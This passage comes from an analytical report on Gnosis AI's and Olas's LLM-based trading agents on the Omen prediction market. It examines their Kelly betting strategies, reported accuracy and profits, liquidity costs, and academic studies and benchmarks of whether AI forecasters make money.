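At a confidence of 0.3, the stake goes back up to 1.48. When the confidence is below the price, the Kelly function returns a bet on the other outcome. The hybrid keeps the size of that bet but not its direction, so the agent then puts more money on its favourite as its confidence falls.

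### Rebalancing, early sales and guaranteed losses

Strategies produce a target position, which is how much of each outcome the agent should hold. The library compares this with what the agent already holds and works out the trades needed to reach the target. If an agent holds 3 dollars of YES and now wants 1 dollar of NO, it sells the YES tokens and buys NO. When the tokens are worth no more than the amount the agent wants to sell, the library sells all of them.

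This can lead to needless trades. In the Kelly example, the agent's own purchase raised the price from 0.50 to 0.57. If the agent returns a day later with the same estimate of 0.70, an exact Kelly calculation at the new price gives a target of about 1.10 xDai. The agent's tokens are worth more than that, so it would apparently sell some, even though neither its forecast nor anyone else's has changed. A better calculation would count the tokens the agent owns as part of its wealth.

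The default strategy avoids this by adding the value of the existing position to its tiny bet. An agent that predicts the same outcome again buys a little more of it, and one that switches its prediction moves its whole position to the other outcome. The hybrid also adds the existing position to its maximum.

By default, the newer Kelly classes also take profits by selling a position once it has gained value. Suppose an agent bought YES at 0.53, the price is now 0.65, and the agent still estimates the probability at 0.70. Selling secures a gain and frees the money for other bets, but it gives up 0.05 xDai of expected value per token. One variant of the GPT-4o agent holds its positions until the market resolves, to test whether the larger final payouts increase profit.

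Finally, the library checks whether the purchase would lose money even if the agent is right. Each winning token pays one unit of currency, so a stake of 1 xDai has to buy more than one token to make a profit. With a 2% fee and an average price of 0.99 before the fee, it buys only 0.99 tokens. In that case, the library raises an error and stops the run instead of skipping the trade.

In a constant-product pool without a fee this can't happen, because a stake always buys more tokens than the amount of xDai spent. The check doesn't compare the price with the agent's probability, so the maximum-accuracy agent that pays 0.80 for a token it values at 0.60 passes easily.

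### The agents' settings

The agent repository's documentation lists the settings of several agents.

| Agent | Strategy | Range of maximum position | Price-impact cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Prophet | Full Kelly | $1–5 | 0.7 |
| o1-preview Prophet | Full Kelly | $2–6 | 0.2922 |
| GPTRAgent | Full Kelly | $0.10–8 | 0.57 |
| Known Outcome Agent | Full Kelly | $1–2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o Prophet for several outcomes | Full Kelly | $0.01–0.75 | 0.068 |
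| Gemini 2.0 Flash Prophet | Full Kelly | $1–5.95 | 1.38 |
| o3-mini Prophet | Maximum expected value | $0.50–1 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 Prophet | Maximum accuracy | $1–6.50 | None |
| Berlin2 search agent, variable stakes | Hybrid | $1–6 | None |

The dollar ranges limit the maximum position, and a Kelly bet can be much smaller than the lower limit. The code sets the maximum at 95% of the agent's balance, then raises or lowers it to fit the range. A GPT-4o agent with $3 has a maximum position of $2.85, and one with $20 has a maximum of $5. With 50 cents, the maximum would still be $1, and the balance check would stop the run.

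These settings are mostly for Omen. According to *Kelly betting*, agents fall back to tiny bets on other markets where full Kelly doesn't yet work properly. A profit or loss on those markets would therefore be weak evidence of how the same agent would do with its normal stakes.

Caps such as 0.2922 look like the output of an automatic search. Release notes reproduced by Safety, which checks Python packages for security flaws, support this. According to these notes, the team used Optuna and KFold to find the best strategy for an agent, and also added financial measures to its tests of strategies on past data. Optuna is a program that tries many combinations of settings and concentrates on the promising ones. KFold divides the data into several parts, so that developers can choose settings on some parts and test them on the rest.

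This reduces the risk of choosing settings that only suited a few lucky bets, but the extra decimal places probably mean little. Once a cap is too high to limit any bet in the data, all higher values score the same in the search. A cap of 1.38 can't limit any purchase at a quoted price above 0.42, and it may have no effect in many markets.

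## Reported accuracy, profit and liquidity

There are only a few published figures on the performance of Gnosis AI's own agents. In the July 2024 launch post, Gnosis said that its top agents bet on the right outcome around 65% of the time. It did not give the number of bets, the period they covered or the profit. For details, it referred readers to a live dashboard on Dune, a site for charting blockchain data. The dashboard also tracked agents from Olas and another project, Agentcoin.

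An accuracy figure for the top agents is likely to overstate their true accuracy. If ten agents each have a true accuracy of 55% and make 50 bets with independent errors, the highest observed accuracy will be about 66% on average, through luck alone. An agent can also score well without skill if one answer is more common, a tendency the skew agent tries to exploit.

The second figure is for the GPT-4o Prophet agent, which Gnosis's undated hackathon guide, *Welcome Hackathon Participants!*, lists at the top of the leaderboard with a 60% success rate and $834.73 in profits. This is better evidence than the first figure because it includes profit, but the guide doesn't give the number of bets or the total staked. At its current limit of $5 per position, the agent would need at least 1,670 bets to make that profit if it earned 10% on the money staked. With a few lucky bets on unlikely outcomes,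 it could have needed far fewer. It is also unclear whether the profit is net of payments for language models and searches.

Other agents did worse. The DeepSeek R1 Prophet agent ran out of funds, and the team suspended it. This may be because its maximum-accuracy strategy doesn't take the price into account, but one agent isn't enough evidence to tell. The agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were not yet profitable and placed only tiny bets.

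The only cost Gnosis has published is the General Agent's model fees, about $0.25 per run, which is large compared with the bets. An agent that earns 5% on its stakes has to bet $5 per run just to cover those fees.

### Olas's results on Omen

Olas has published much more, but about its own agents, which use different software. In November 2024, Olas reported 79% accuracy, more than 300 agents active each day and over 340,000 transactions a month. Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) reports that 362 of its Omen agents were active on 14 June 2026, and that they had made 14.3 million transactions since July 2023. Their accuracy averaged 68% over the previous 30 days.

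The drop from 79% to 68% may not be a real decline. Olas has measured accuracy daily only since late 2025, so the older figure must come from another calculation, possibly on a different set of agents or questions.

Olas's transaction counts include redemptions of winnings and payments to the separate agents that supply forecasts, as well as bets. Its agents made about 521,000 transactions in the 30 days to mid-June, or about 46 per active agent per day. According to Gnosis's guide, about ten new Omen markets open each day, so a large share of these transactions probably weren't first bets on new markets.

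None of this shows that the agents profit from trading. Olas says people who run its agents can potentially also earn staking rewards, which are payments for locking up tokens in the project. An operator could therefore make a profit overall while the agent's bets lose money, so hundreds of active agents are weak evidence that betting on Omen is profitable.

### Why accuracy doesn't show profit

A winning token pays one xDai whatever the agent paid for it. If an agent buys the same number of tokens on every question, then

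profit per token = accuracy − average price paid

An agent with 65% accuracy that pays 0.70 per token loses an average of 0.05 on each, or about 7% of its stake. At an average price of 0.55, it would earn 18%. When stakes vary, profit also depends on whether the agent bets more on the questions it gets right.

Accuracy and the favourite's price are both higher on easy questions. An agent that backs the favourite in markets priced at 0.90 should be right about 90% of the time and make no profit. This could explain part of the high accuracy figures for both projects, but it is impossible to tell how much without the prices.

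Gnosis's guide says a new agent may go into production if its accuracy is at least 50%, which it calls a "proxy for not losing money". This rule can approve agents that lose money and reject profitable ones. An agent that pays 0.80 for favourites and wins half its bets loses 37.5% of its stakes. One that buys long shots at 0.20 and wins 30% of its bets earns a 50% return.

The rule works best for very small bets in new markets, where the price starts at 0.50. But the agent's own purchase raises the price, so an agent staking 1 xDai in a new 10-and-10 pool needs 52.4% accuracy to break even. A stake of 5 xDai buys 8.33 tokens at 0.60 each, so the agent needs 60%, the GPT-4o agent's reported success rate. If that agent made a profit, it must have found better prices, staked less, or bet more when it was right.

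The 50% threshold is a very weak test of skill. The coin-flip agent would pass it at least half the time, and with stakes of 1 xDai in fresh pools it would lose about 4.5% of its money on average. A better rule would compare the agent's winnings with its stakes and model fees. The guide asks participants to consider costs, but the 50% rule doesn't include them.

### When a better forecast makes money

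An agent whose probabilities are more accurate than the market's can still lose money, depending on how it bets. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) works out when accuracy leads to profit. Most of the team is at the University of Chicago, and Kagan works for the exchange Kalshi.

They measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting her true belief. Squared error is the usual example. For each such rule there is a matching way to bet, and its expected profit is

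score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the market price. Divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and is never negative. Liquidity loss is the extra cost that arises because buying moves the price.

Because of the divergence term, a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have a positive expected profit. In one of the paper's examples, the price of YES is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60 and the forecaster says 0.90. Her forecast is much worse than the market's, but if she can buy at a fixed price of 0.50, her expected profit is 0.10 per token, because she correctly judged YES to be underpriced.

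An automated market maker removes this bonus. Gu and colleagues show that when a trader buys until the price equals her forecast, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel, so her expected profit equals the score gap. The same holds in Omen's constant-product pools if there are no fees and nobody adds or removes funds. In the 10-and-10 pool, the forecaster who says 0.90 would spend 20 xDai to push the price to 0.90 and would lose 4 xDai on average.

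If she makes a smaller error and says 0.70 when the true probability is 0.60, she is as far off as the market, and trading until the price reaches 0.70 loses her about 0.04 xDai on average. If she stops after staking 1 xDai, she gains about 0.15 xDai on average. The small positions that Gnosis's agents take therefore protect against overconfidence, as long as the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the market price.

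Gu and colleagues tested betting strategies on 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. The questions came from Kalshi and Polymarket, and each combination covered at least 600 resolved events. The simulation used recorded buying and selling prices but assumed bets didn't move them.

Five of the 18 clearly beat the market on squared error: two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. With stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price, they returned 26% to 39%. One version of GPT-5.5 appeared less accurate than the market but still returned about 17%. Most of the others returned close to zero.

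These results support Gnosis's hope that AI traders could improve on market prices, at least for the best models of mid-2026, but the returns wouldn't carry over to Omen. For the top performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27 of the 39 percentage points of return came from divergence, which price impact can cancel in a small pool.

In the same simulation, the Kelly rule wiped out the bankrolls of many models, including the most accurate one, because it bets too much when forecasts are wrong. Some of the losses may also have come from an error in the formula. The paper gives the Kelly stake as |p − q| / (1 − q) of the bettor's wealth for forecast p and price q, and allows borrowing if this exceeds 1. For a bet on NO with a forecast of 0.50 and a price of 0.90, that formula gives four times the bettor's wealth, while the correct stake is 0.44 of it. If the simulation applied the formula as written, it caused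 some of the losses. Gnosis's agents cap each position at a few dollars, so they couldn't lose everything this quickly.

The team also ran a small live test on Kalshi in April and May 2026. A Gemini 3 agent started with $200 and ended 26 days later with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Its win rate was only 50.9%, well below the accuracy Gnosis and Olas report, which illustrates that accuracy is a poor guide to profit.

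That account balance reflects exchange fees but apparently not the cost of the model. The agent made 1,605 forecasts for a profit of about $161, so it covered its costs only if each forecast cost less than 10 cents. At the General Agent's cost of 25 cents per forecast, they would have cost $401. With more capital, the agent could have placed larger bets on the same forecasts, but larger bets move prices more. The researchers did not present a month of trading as proof of a reliable edge.

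### Two benchmarks in which models lost money

The models have done worse in other tests. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on betting in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each model received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, wrote its own prediction software, and had to place at least one bet every matchday. After each matchday it saw the results and could revise its approach.

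All five models lost money on average over five runs each. GPT-5.4 did best, losing 7.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 11.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 66%, although it was the top performer in the study by Gu and colleagues. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The losses came mainly from poor forecasting, since every model's probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers' on the bets it placed.

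Some models also failed to carry out their plans. In seven runs the model wrote code for Kelly bets but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, couldn't get it to run, and ended one run by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Gnosis's design avoids this kind of mistake because ordinary code sizes the bets, though that code also had faults.

The task was hard because the bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, the Premier League attracts a lot of expert money, and the models couldn't search the web. Grady and colleagues also gave the task to a person with two years' experience of football modelling, who made 5.1% on 39 bets. One season is a small sample, though, and by their own probabilities the person's strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. Omen's questions are more varied and its prices are probably less accurate, so a model that fails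 against bookmakers might still do well there.

*ForecastGym* (November 2026) is a benchmark closer to what the Prophet agents do, because it turns forecasts of future events into trades. It included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which each made between 214 and 278 trades without seeing the market price. When they held their positions until the question was settled, they lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar staked. The uncertainty is large. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 23.7 cents to a gain of 18.8 cents.

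The same four models did worse when they sold early, losing between 10.9 and 13.8 cents per dollar when they sold at the benchmark's next snapshot of the market. This somewhat supports Gnosis's variant that holds its positions to the end, although the usual Gnosis agents sell early only after a gain.

Claude Sonnet 5 clearly beat the market in one study and may have lost to it in the other, so the choice of questions, prompts and betting rule seems to matter about as much as the model. Neither study used Omen prices or Gnosis's code. None of the tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

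### Who pays for the liquidity

Gnosis's flywheel also needs liquidity. Trader agents add trades and can make prices more accurate, but they use liquidity paid for by funders, including the funder agents that Gnosis built to create markets.

A trader who knows the true probability p can expect to take a definite amount from a new pool of n YES and n NO tokens. If there is no fee and she trades until the price equals p, her expected profit is

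n(1 − 2√(p(1 − p)))

In the 10-and-10 pool with a true probability of 0.70, the trader spends 5.28 xDai on 8.73 tokens and expects to gain 0.83 xDai, which is also the funder's expected loss. This expected loss grows quickly as the answer becomes more certain.

| True probability of YES | Traders' expected gain and funder's expected loss, in xDai |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 |
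| 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 8.01 |

Adding agents doesn't increase this total. The pool's final contents depend only on the final price, so ten agents that together move the price to 0.70 share the same 0.83. Agents can also win money from one another, but then some of them must lose it.

Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance*, the page for an early hackathon, describes 900 Omen markets opened between August and October, each with only 10 xDai of liquidity, and ten closing every day. Traders could therefore win at most 100 xDai a day in total from the markets' funders. Split among the 375 Olas agents active on an average day in mid-2026, that maximum would be 27 cents each. If the true probabilities were typically 0.80 or 0.20, each agent would get about 5 cents. Pool sizes may have changed since the hackathon, but they would have to be much larger to support hundreds of agents that pay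 for model calls.

The GPT-4o agent earned $834.73, which equals all the money in 83 such pools. It could have earned this over a long period, but some of it probably came from less accurate traders.

Kleros, the dispute service, offered hackathon prizes worth about $5,000 for the agents with the highest trading profits over two weeks. The markets due to close in those weeks held only about 1,400 xDai from their funders, and the organisers seem to have known that these pools alone wouldn't attract developers. The ranking ignored what each agent spent on AI, so a developer could win with an agent that lost money overall.

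A fee of 0.83 xDai may be good value for a forecast that moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.70. The funder pays little if the traders have no new information, and she can't lose more than she put in.

However, she could more cheaply run one of the open-source agents herself and read its answer, perhaps for about 25 cents. The market is worth the extra money if it attracts several good forecasters and gives more weight to the better ones. If only one agent trades, or many similar agents do, she would pay more for much the same estimate.

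Trading fees recover some of the loss. With a 2% fee, the informed trader's purchase in the 0.70 example would bring in about 0.11 xDai in fees. To recover the full 0.83 xDai, the pool would need about 42 xDai of trading, over four times the money in it, and much of that would have to come from people trading back and forth without better information. Doubling the pool to attract traders would also double the funder's expected loss.

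### The project in late 2026

Public signs of work by Gnosis AI have become scarce. In its July 2025 post on AI agents, Gnosis invited developers to use its agents but gave no results for them. It instead cited Olas's 361 daily agents and 8.2 million transactions. Olas's daily agent count was almost the same eleven months later, so its group of agents on Omen has stayed active without growing much.

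According to Good First Issue's *gnosis/prediction-market-agent-tooling*, a listing for people looking for open-source projects to join, the last code change to the tooling library was on 10 December 2025. The library had 112 open bug reports and requests. The listing was last updated on 14 December, so it wouldn't show any work done in 2026.

In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Gnosis (2026) covered its blockchain, payment card, consumer app and the Circles currency, but didn't mention Gnosis AI, the agents, Omen or prediction markets. The team may still be active, but agents trading on Omen evidently weren't a priority. Gnosis Chain handled about 8.9 million transactions in June, when Olas's agents accounted for roughly 6% of the chain's activity.

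Olas (2026) reported in April that its new agents on Polymarket, a larger market than Omen, had made nearly 14,700 trades across 1,750 markets. Its older agents, now called Omenstrat, still trade on Omen. Olas publishes how many transactions they make but not how much money they bet, so the counts don't measure Omen's trading volume.

It is unclear whether any of Gnosis AI's own agents are still trading. The most recent trace of an Omen agent is from Olas. QuickNode's *dune-gilfen05 by Olas*, an entry in a public registry of AI agents, shows registry activity on 19 November 2026, which doesn't necessarily mean the agent placed a bet.
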